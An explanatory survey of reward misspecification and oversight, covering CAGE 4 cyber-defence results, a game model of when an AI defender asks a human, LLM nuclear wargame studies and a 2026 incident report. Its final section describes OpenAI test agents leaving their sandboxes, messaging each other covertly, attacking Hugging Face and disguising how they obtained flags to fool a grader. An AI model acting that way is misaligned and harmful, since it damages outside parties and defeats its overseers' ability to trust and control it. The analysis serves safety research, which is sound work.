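CAGE Challenge 4 has a team of defenders and a larger network, whose users can let the attacker in by falling for a phishing message. The reward counts those users' lost work, including work that fails because a defender is restoring the machine (*HiComm*, 2026). This corrects one omission in the earlier reward, but the two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, are still sensitive to the choice of attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker script that took control of machines faster and spent more of its time causing damage. Against it, KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's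 from 136 to 843.

A harsher attacker would hurt any defender, so part of that sixfold increase is weak evidence about these two defenders. But Rice and colleagues' figures imply that a simple rule with perfect knowledge of the attacker's position would have lost only about 270 points. No real defender has such knowledge, but the gap suggests that much of the loss was avoidable. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate attackers automatically and worsened the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders by an average of 628%.

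The reward formula was the same against the old and new attackers. The defenders had learned to score well against the attackers they trained with, so the choice of training attacker was in effect part of their specification.

### A hidden charge and lost orders

Rice and colleagues also found that the CAGE 4 simulator deducts a point for every Restore, a penalty missing from the published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses against the standard attacker. Actions in this challenge can take several steps, and the simulator discards, without an error message, any order sent to a defender that is still busy. If the discarded order was a Restore, the team still loses the point.

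Anyone who tried to supervise the defenders could be seriously misled, because orders given while a defender is busy may not take effect. Rice and colleagues built a supervising program that could see the true state of the network and order a Restore wherever the attacker had a foothold. Against the harsher attacker, only 60% of the program's orders took effect with KEEP and 36% with H-MARL. When the program waited until the defender was free, 99% took effect, and the average results improved by 173 points with KEEP and 316 with H-MARL. A person in the program's place would have had the right information and given sensible orders, but many of those orders would not have been carried out.

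### When a defender would ask a human

The defender could ask for help when it is unsure, instead of waiting for a supervisor to intervene. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) worked out when it would have a reason to ask. They extended the *off-switch game*, a model in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants can do better by letting that person overrule it.

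The game has three players: a defender, an adversary and a human who advises the defender. The adversary chooses between two actions, α and β. The defender can choose either of these or ask the human, an option written ω. For a network defender, α might mean disconnecting a suspicious server and β leaving it running. The defender's payoffs are as follows.

| Defender's choice | If the adversary plays α | If the adversary plays β |
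|---|---|---|
| α | a | b |
| β | c | d |
| ω, and the human picks the better action | the larger of a and c | the larger of b and d |
| ω, and the human picks the worse action | the smaller of a and c | the smaller of b and d |

The players have different information:

- The adversary knows the payoffs, but not how unsure the defender is about them or that a human is advising it.
- The defender does not know the payoffs. It assigns a probability to each set of payoffs it considers possible, and from these it works out how likely the adversary is to play α or β.
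- The human knows the payoffs and sees the adversary's move. The human picks the better action for the defender with probability p and the worse one with probability 1 − p.

Theorem 1 states that the defender has a reason to ask if asking has a higher expected payoff than α and also a higher expected payoff than β. The paper writes this as two long inequalities, which become shorter with two new symbols. Let A be the expected advantage of α over β, counting cases where β is better as zero, and let B be the expected advantage of β over α, counted in the same way. If the defender expects the adversary to play α with probability u and β with probability v, then

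A = u·E[max(a − c, 0)] + v·E[max(b − d, 0)]

B = u·E[max(c − a, 0)] + v·E[max(d − b, 0)]

where E is the average over the payoffs the defender considers possible. The theorem's two conditions are then

pB > (1 − p)A and pA > (1 − p)B.

The first condition compares asking with always choosing α. Asking does better when the human correctly picks β and worse when the human wrongly picks β. The second condition makes the same comparison with always choosing β. Together they require p to be greater than the larger of A and B, divided by A + B.

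Three corollaries follow:

- **If p = 1, the defender asks whenever it is unsure.** The conditions become B > 0 and A > 0. Dable-Heath and colleagues state this for any uncertainty about the payoffs, but the uncertainty has to affect which action is better. A defender that is sure α is best, and unsure only by how much, gains nothing by asking.
- **If p = 1/2, the defender never strictly prefers to ask.** The human is in effect tossing a coin. The conditions become B > A and A > B, which cannot both be true. At most, asking is as good as acting, when A = B.
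- **If p = 0, the defender never has a reason to ask.** This human always picks the worse action. The conditions would require A and B to be negative, and neither can be.

### An example with a fixed attacker

Suppose the attacker always makes the same move, so the defender is unsure only about the payoffs. The defender prefers to disconnect the suspicious server. With probability q ≥ 1/2, disconnecting has a payoff of 4 and leaving the server running has a payoff of 2. With probability 1 − q, the payoffs are reversed, perhaps because a hospital ward depends on the server.

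Disconnecting the server has an expected payoff of 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q. Asking has an expected payoff of 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, because a correct answer leads to a payoff of 4 and a wrong one to a payoff of 2. The defender therefore asks only if p > q, that is, if the human is more likely to be right than the defender's own first choice.

The paper's game does not penalize the time a human takes to answer. Suppose we extend the game so that this delay reduces the defender's payoff by k. Asking then yields a payoff of 2 + 2p − k, and the defender asks only if p > q + k/2.

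| Defender's confidence, q | Asks if the human is right more often than | The same, with a delay cost of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | never asks |
| 0.99 | 99% | never asks |

If waiting for an answer does even a little harm, a fairly confident defender should act without asking a human, however good the human's judgment is. This harm, k, could be large on a network where an intruder spreads within minutes. It would be larger still for a Patriot battery with a missile about a minute away.

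The more serious limit is that q measures the defender's confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose q is 0.99 but the ward does depend on the server. The defender expects 3.98 from disconnecting it and 3.90 from asking a human who is right 95% of the time, so it disconnects the server and gets 2, when asking would have yielded 3.90 on average. A defender that is confident in a wrong goal therefore does not ask the human, even though such a defender most needs correction.

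A defender trained on a fixed reward, like those in CAGE, treats its goal as certain. In this model its q is 1, so it would never gain by asking. To change that, the designer would have to make it uncertain about the specific reward values that are wrong. A designer who had set the penalty for losing a user's machine at 0.1, and saw nothing wrong with that, would have no reason to do so.

Like the attackers that Gan and colleagues studied, an attacker might also use deception, in this case to persuade the defender that it does not need to ask its adviser. The game does not model this because its adversary does not know that the defender has an adviser.

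### Two agents with one supervisor

Dable-Heath and colleagues also consider two autonomous agents that can each consult the same human. The agents are unsure whether they are playing a *monotone* game, in which each agent has one best action whatever the other does, or a *harmonic* game, such as rock-paper-scissors, in which the best action depends on what the other does.

If both possible games are monotone, a more reliable human makes the agents more willing to ask. If one is monotone and the other harmonic, an agent may, under some conditions, ask less often as the human becomes more reliable. The paper calls this "counterintuitive" and does not explain it in detail. A possible reason is that when agents choose at random in a Nash equilibrium, each agent's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. The guard with two sites, for example, chose the split that made both sites equally attractive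 to the attacker. A more reliable human changes both agents' payoffs, and the new equilibrium may involve fewer questions.

The result comes from calculations on particular small games, so it does not show how often real systems would behave this way. Under some conditions, both agents always asked. Still, the result means a designer cannot assume that a group of agents will ask a better supervisor more questions, even if each agent would do so alone.

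The analysis also assumes that the agents' beliefs stay fixed. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect that agents that learn from a human's answers would become certain of the human's preferences and eventually stop asking, unless the human was perfectly reliable. In the example above, each answer could raise q until it exceeded p. Not asking would save time if the agent had learned the preferences correctly, but if it had learned them wrongly or they later changed, its error would go uncorrected. They suggest limiting how far agents can move from their initial beliefs, but do not test this.

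Larger problems are harder to analyse. The theorem requires one inequality for every action other than asking, so a CAGE 2 defender with an added option to ask would need 145 inequalities. With more actions and adversaries, finding the equilibrium also takes a lot of computation. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect less asking in larger systems, because the agents would learn less from the human's answer. They also say an agent that asked before every action would no longer be autonomous, and they leave open how to limit questions to critical moments.

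The human in the model is also unusually well informed. Real security teams learn about an intrusion from alerts, which Rice and colleagues note are mostly noise, and may not know the attacker's latest move. Their p could easily be lower than the defender's q, in which case the defender would be right not to ask.

### Inferring what the attacker wants

A defender can also learn what is at stake from the attacker's behaviour. A thief may want payment details, while a saboteur may want the computer that controls a factory's machines, and the best defence against one may not stop the other. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's goal from its actions, normally assuming that the agent is not trying to hide that goal. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to an attacker who may be trying to hide it.

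In their game, the attacker knows its own goal, θ, and the defender has only a probability for each possible goal, b(θ). Both see the state of the network and each other's past actions. After the attacker takes an action x, the probability of each goal becomes

b′(θ) = π(x | θ)b(θ) / Σ π(x | θ′)b(θ′),

where π(x | θ) is how often an attacker with goal θ would take that action in the current state, and the sum runs over all the possible goals. Suppose theft and sabotage are equally likely at first, and that saboteurs scan the control computer 80% of the time and thieves 20%. After one such scan, the probability of sabotage rises from 50% to 80%. But a thief who knows that the defender reasons this way can scan the control computer as often as a saboteur would. The scan then carries no information, and the probability stays at 50%.

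The defender cannot do this calculation without knowing how attackers with each goal would behave. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive the defender's plan from a second, "dual" game, in which the defender keeps a running number for each goal instead of a probability. The plan prepares for the attacker who would do the most damage and adapts during the game. In simulated attacks on a network, it did better than plans from earlier methods, which infer the attacker's goal once and then treat it as settled.

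The method assumes that the two sides' interests are exactly opposed and that the defender starts with a complete list of the attacker's possible goals. If the real goal is missing from that list, the defender cannot infer it, however long it watches.

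## AI models playing national leaders in a nuclear crisis

The network defenders in the CAGE simulations learned from a numerical reward, but a large language model can take its goal from a few paragraphs of text, with no further training. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. In 20 of the games, at least one side reached the level of using nuclear weapons. Both the models and the game's scoring contributed to this result.

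### How the game worked

The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Payne made President Alpha cautious and worried about looking weak, and Premier Beta unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures.

In each turn, each model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides choose their actions at the same time.

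The models choose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne adapted from one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and another action returns all forces to where they were before the crisis. The next 11 are diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves, followed by nine nuclear moves short of all-out war and finally a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each step a number, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

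The game also included accidents. Whenever a side chose one of the nuclear steps, there was a 5% to 15% chance that its action would be one to three steps higher than it had chosen. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but the opponent saw only the action. At 10% a turn, the chance of at least one accident in ten such turns is 65%. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The models played 329 turns in total.

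### What the models did

Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95% of games, and threats of strategic strikes on the enemy's cities in 76%. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also gives 95%, but as the share of games in which both sides at least hinted at using nuclear weapons.

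The 95% may slightly overstate actual nuclear use because it covers every step numbered 450 or higher, including two that are threats. It is also a share of games, and each game gave the models many chances to escalate. The 329 turns contained 658 decisions. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above in turns that were followed by another, and the last turns of 21 games can have added at most 42 more. So the models chose this level in at most 70 of 658 decisions, or about 11%.

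The table leaves out games against copies when counting wins but includes them in the other columns.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical use or higher | A strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

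No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it usually announced restraint and kept its word, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use in every game. In the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a battlefield nuclear weapon and won. It chose a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

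Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Of 268 such moves, only 25% were followed by the opponent choosing a lower step. Accidental escalations made this worse because opponents treated them as aggression. Payne's instructions invited the models to consider telling the opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none did. Some models treated the confusion as an advantage, since an opponent that thought them reckless might give way.

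### What the scoring rewarded

Victory depended on "territory", a single number that stood for any kind of strategic advantage. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory from the other, and the wider the gap between the steps, the more it gained. A side that got five points ahead won outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

Nuclear strikes hurt both sides in the game by destroying their forces, but losing a city did not lower the score. The exception was at the top of the escalation ladder, where the game ended in mutual destruction if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn.

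Another rule made first use of nuclear weapons more attractive. Until someone had used one, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities (step 850) counted as only 350, while a limited nuclear strike counted as its full 450. Payne wanted to preserve the line between conventional and nuclear war by giving little credit for empty threats. But against an opponent using only conventional forces, firing a tactical weapon gained more territory than threatening to fire a strategic one.

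A real leader would want territory but also want the country to survive. Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, with territory as a proxy, and acknowledges that the code did not make this explicit. The score was misspecified for a national leader because it ranked a nuclear war that ended with a little more land above a peaceful standoff that ended with a little less.

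The models could not see the numbers on the ladder, but they could see the territorial balance and the results of earlier turns, so they could learn which moves gained territory. GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric".

The written scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one crisis, Payne told both leaders that appearing weak would drive their allies to the rival. In another, defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the leadership, and "all options must be considered". In a third, the enemy was about to launch a first strike, and survival required "decisive nuclear action". Claude, playing a rising power, cited the line "this opportunity may not come again" as an instruction to press its advantage. These scenarios make it less surprising that no model chose a concession.

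### A two-move example

A much simpler game shows the effect of leaving out the damage from war. Each side can only hold or escalate, and they play one turn. A side that escalates alone gains 2 from the other, and neither side gains anything if both make the same move. In the last column, each side also loses 3 if both escalate.

| Your move | The other side's move | Your result, territory only | Your result with a cost of war |
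|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | Escalate | −2 | −2 |
| Escalate | Hold | 2 | 2 |
| Escalate | Escalate | 0 | −3 |

When only territory counts, escalating is the best response to either move. If the other side holds, you get 2 instead of 0, and if it escalates, you get 0 instead of −2. Mutual escalation is therefore the only Nash equilibrium. Payne compares the structure of the tournament to a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In this example, the two sides have no such reason to cooperate, because mutual restraint scores the same on territory as mutual escalation.

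With the penalty for war included, holding becomes the best response to escalation, because −2 is better than −3. Each side still gains by escalating if the other holds. Game theorists call this game *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It has an equilibrium in which you escalate and the other side holds, and another with the roles reversed.

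The game also has an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. If the other side escalates with probability p, escalating gives you 2(1 − p) − 3p on average and holding gives you −2p. These are equal when p = 2/3, so both sides escalate at once 4/9 of the time (44%). If each side's loss when both escalate is c instead of 3, and c is more than 2, the probability becomes p = 2/c. With a loss of 200, p is 1%, and both sides escalate together once in 10,000 plays. If c is less than 2, escalating is the best move whatever the other side does. As with the guard and the two sites, the specification needs roughly the right numbers as well as the right items.

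The example also helps explain why threats failed in the tournament. In chicken, a side that convinces the other it will escalate can expect the other to hold. When only territory counts, a convincing threat does not make the other side hold, because the best response to escalation is more escalation. The tournament game also had 30 steps, unequal forces, combat losses and a memory of earlier turns, so the example shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

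### What a deadline does

Payne's games with deadlines used different crisis scenarios from the open-ended games, so the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario. The contest over minerals is the most informative because its scenario described no threat to anyone's survival. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in both of its games in that scenario and won both.

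Stronger evidence comes from a simpler experiment that changed only what the players knew about the ending. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. Any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran this with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, 20 times each.

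Each game could last up to ten rounds. War ended 65% of games when the models were not told this limit, and all 80 games when they were. The models often explained that each side should attack in round ten because there is no future peace to protect. Since both sides can foresee that, they have no reason to keep the peace in round nine, and so on back to the start. In 60 of those 80 games, the war began in the first round.

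A deadline had a similar effect in Payne's tournament, where a side that struck in the last turn faced no reply. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout, but the score a side could expect from a strike depended on when it struck.

### Games that set a different goal

If the scoring caused much of the escalation, models should escalate less in games without it. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. In the first two, the AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war in both, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations in the first. In the third, one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon in use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and stress that their set-up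 differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected far more data, about 380,000 answers from eight models. They gave the models a situation and a fixed set of options, and did not keep score. Each of their 76 crisis scenarios had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% across models.

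Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of alarming language by adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points. The shift in Payne's games was far larger. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of open-ended games and 100% of games with deadlines. Dramatic wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain that shift, although a single question cannot reproduce the pressure of a long game.

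Payne's earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), also suggests that the set-up matters. Models facing international disputes could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they chose to escalate in only one of more than 700 decisions.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the scoring, because each also changed the models, the story or the length of play. Together, though, they are strong evidence against the idea that language models use nuclear weapons whatever their goal.

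### How far instructions change the result

Operators usually cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can rewrite its instructions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment on escalation, which gave these operators reason to worry. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. Each day the nations chose from 27 kinds of action, which the researchers scored from −2 for making peace to 60 for a nuclear strike.

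All five models escalated at first, and their later escalations followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare in most models.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partly replicated this game with a small model, Mistral-7B, using the scenario that began without a war or cyber-attack. They ran each version ten times. The most effective change was a short instruction to write private thoughts about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk" before acting, which cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. An instruction to think about balancing objectives and risks cut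 it by 28%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%, so the model escalated less when asked to apply an idea than when only given one.

Elbaum and Panter also lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. With the temperature almost at zero and the instructions unchanged, the score fell by 48%. This suggests that many of the escalations were unlikely choices that the model made by chance. One nuclear strike scores 60, so a few such choices can raise the average a lot.

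Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a simple instruction can have a large effect on one weak model, which they chose because they expected it to escalate easily. But the game did not measure whether nations achieved their aims, so a nation could not lose by showing restraint. Every nation also received the same instruction. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against opponents that did not, and it lost every time. An operator who adds a calming instruction to only one side's adviser would put that side in the same position, and Elbaum and Panter's experiment does not show how well the instruction would work there.

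Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that even the language of the instructions can affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In the final round of a game, the model advises the only nuclear power, whose leaders expect it to win. Launching always brings victory, and the victim cannot retaliate. The instructions do not mention civilians or morality. Touchent tested nine models 30 times in each of four languages and varied how well the adviser's side was doing. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English, with the Japanese figure after the slash.

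| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Japanese made the Claude models and Gemini Pro less likely to launch in several cases. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 or the four models not shown, all of which launched in most runs in every language.

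Touchent varied the language of the question and the language Claude Sonnet was told to reason in, to test which mattered more. In a scenario where its side was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when it read and reasoned in English, 80% when it read Japanese and reasoned in English, and 37% when it read English and reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs that the instructions had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that this comes from Japanese writing about Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the training data, which is plausible but untested.

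The same experiment accidentally produced a more worrying result. Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs when it had no instruction about how to think, and in 93% when the added sentence told it to do all its analysis in English. Nobody would expect that sentence to affect a decision about nuclear war. Instructions can clearly reduce escalation, but an operator who has tested one wording knows little about how the model will behave with another.

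### Different models under the same rules

Every model in Touchent's game had the same goal, and launching was always the winning move. But in English, Claude Opus launched only when its side was losing, while GPT-5.2 always launched, so the difference must come from the models.

Payne's tournament allows a similar comparison, because different pairings of models played the same crisis over alliances with the same scoring, although each pairing played it only once. Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic threat within a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

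Payne calls GPT-5.2's restraint in such games "pathologically passive". Judged by the score, this is accurate, because the restraint led to defeat or stalemate. But by the standards of most real governments, the game between the two copies had the best result of the tournament, because nobody used a nuclear weapon and one side lost only a little territory.

Claude, by contrast, matched its actions to its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, which built trust. At the nuclear levels, it usually did more than it had announced. It climbed to the strategic threat in 9 of its 14 games and never went higher. The scoring cannot explain that limit, because a side would have gained still more territory if it alone had launched an all-out attack.

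Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people judge helpful and harmless. On this view, the training sets a high threshold for violence, but the prospect of certain defeat can push the model past it. Payne acknowledges that outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

These tendencies do not carry over neatly from one game to another, so a model's behavior in one game is poor evidence of what it will do in the next. In Chupilkin's experiment, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, was the most warlike of the four, with war in 96.3% of its games across all versions of the game. Claude Sonnet was the most peaceful at 32.5%, and kept the peace in every two-player game with an unknown ending. In Payne's open-ended games, however, Claude exploited a peaceful GPT-5.2. The two experiments used different model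 versions, but they also had different rules.

Jensen and colleagues found that models behaved inconsistently across topics. Gemini was the model most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control about 69% of the time. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases.

The scoring therefore best explains why all three models in Payne's tournament climbed the escalation ladder, refused concessions and answered threats by escalating. The models' own tendencies explain how fast each one climbed, how honestly it signalled and where it stopped. The opponent also mattered, because GPT-5.2's restraint was safe against a copy of itself but disastrous against Claude.

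Payne expected newer versions to replace the tested models soon and reported that some follow-up work was under way. The studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues included newer Claude and Gemini models but used different games, so they do not show whether Payne's results would recur.

### The dispute over AI wargames

Governments and armed forces have long used wargames to study how people might behave in a nuclear crisis, because no war between nuclear powers has ever gone nuclear. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games played entirely by language models cannot serve this purpose, because they produce data about models rather than people. Wargames are meant to show how people make judgments under pressure, and much of their value comes from hearing the players explain their decisions afterwards.

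Payne agrees in part. He presents the results as a form of "machine psychology" and says that simulations would help strategists only if researchers first established where models do and don't reason like people. He also concedes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that the states, forces and victory conditions are artificial. But he hopes that, with such checks, models could play thousands of games and test theories of deterrence that nobody can test in reality. The tournament had no human players under the same rules, so its results don't show whether people would have escalated less. Many people might also have escalated in a game that gave them points for it.

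Others doubt that the models' behaviour matters much for real wars. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that states will not let AI decide on nuclear strikes, partly because an enemy could manipulate the information it receives. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of these decisions, a firmer promise than the Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons. But a model can influence a decision without making it, for example by leaving concessions off the list of options it gives a leader. Elbaum and Panter say the American government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action.

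For that use, it matters why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie blame the training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts seldom appear in the data. Panda and Reddie urge strategists to write more about how to end a nuclear crisis, and even how to accept defeat. Touchent's results fit this explanation, since changing the language may change which writings a model draws on. The low rates of nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study fit it less well, because the models in that study were trained on the same kind of data.

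League and Dawson instead suspect that the models escalated because of the goals the games gave them. They also defend games between models, arguing that people and AI may make future decisions together, so the behaviour of both is worth studying. To settle what caused the escalation, they propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only whether the game sets the players' goals and whether the players choose their moves from a menu. If the escalation disappeared when the players set their own goals, the earlier experiments would mainly have measured the effect of the games' rules.

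## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person told them to. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and meant it to work alone, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The scoring in Payne's nuclear games set the models against each other, but OpenAI's agents had no reason to compete, because one agent's success took nothing away from another's.

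Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents’ messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

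### The test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a *flag*, a hidden piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that block cyber-attacks in its public products. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, virtual computers that were supposed to have no open connection to the internet or to each other.

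The runs began on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. The difference may mean that earlier models got some flags in other ways.

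Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Even if agents discussed all 198, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

### What the grader counted and what the agents believed

Each agent was told to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, and could have submitted them for a perfect score.

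They held back because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. The paper describes a second check, on how the agent obtained the flag, and they assumed that OpenAI used it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The table compares the goals involved.

| Result | What OpenAI wanted | What the grader counted | What the agents believed it counted |
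|---|---|---|---|
| Flag obtained through the specified weakness | Success | Success | Success |
| Flag obtained another way | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Flag obtained another way, with the evidence disguised | Failure | Success | Success |
| Report that the task is impossible | A good answer, if true | Failure | Failure |

An agent with an impossible task believed that the only success it could achieve was the one in the third row. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and tried to mislead the grader about how they had obtained their flags. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, although this did not raise their scores.

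Designers usually respond to reward hacking by checking more carefully how an agent reached its result. In this case, believing that they faced a stricter check made the agents behave worse, because the tasks offered no honest way to pass it. Rewarding the agents for recognising an impossible task would have given them an honest way to succeed, and OpenAI has since begun to add such rewards in training.

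The agents could not easily discover their mistake. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so no agent learned its result and told the others. Some tried to arrange for information about the grader to reach the group after they had finished. The attempts that Wijk and colleagues could follow to the end revealed a little about how the grader ran, but not whether an agent had passed.

OpenAI's training had also rewarded similar conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a software library, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a reward for it. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common during the training that led to the research model. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

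### From one request to 1,200 agents

On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents used the same internal software server, so it left a request for help there. Others found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

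The next morning, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget found the board. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. This agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], became the main organiser. It gave other agents hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with PHASEONE[big].

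The agents divided the work further as the group grew. Some looked for security weaknesses, some searched for login details, and others kept track of who was doing what. They set up shared tools and personal mailboxes, and made rules for reserving equipment that several of them needed.

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On 10 July an agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and posted them. Early on 11 July the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files were about the attack.

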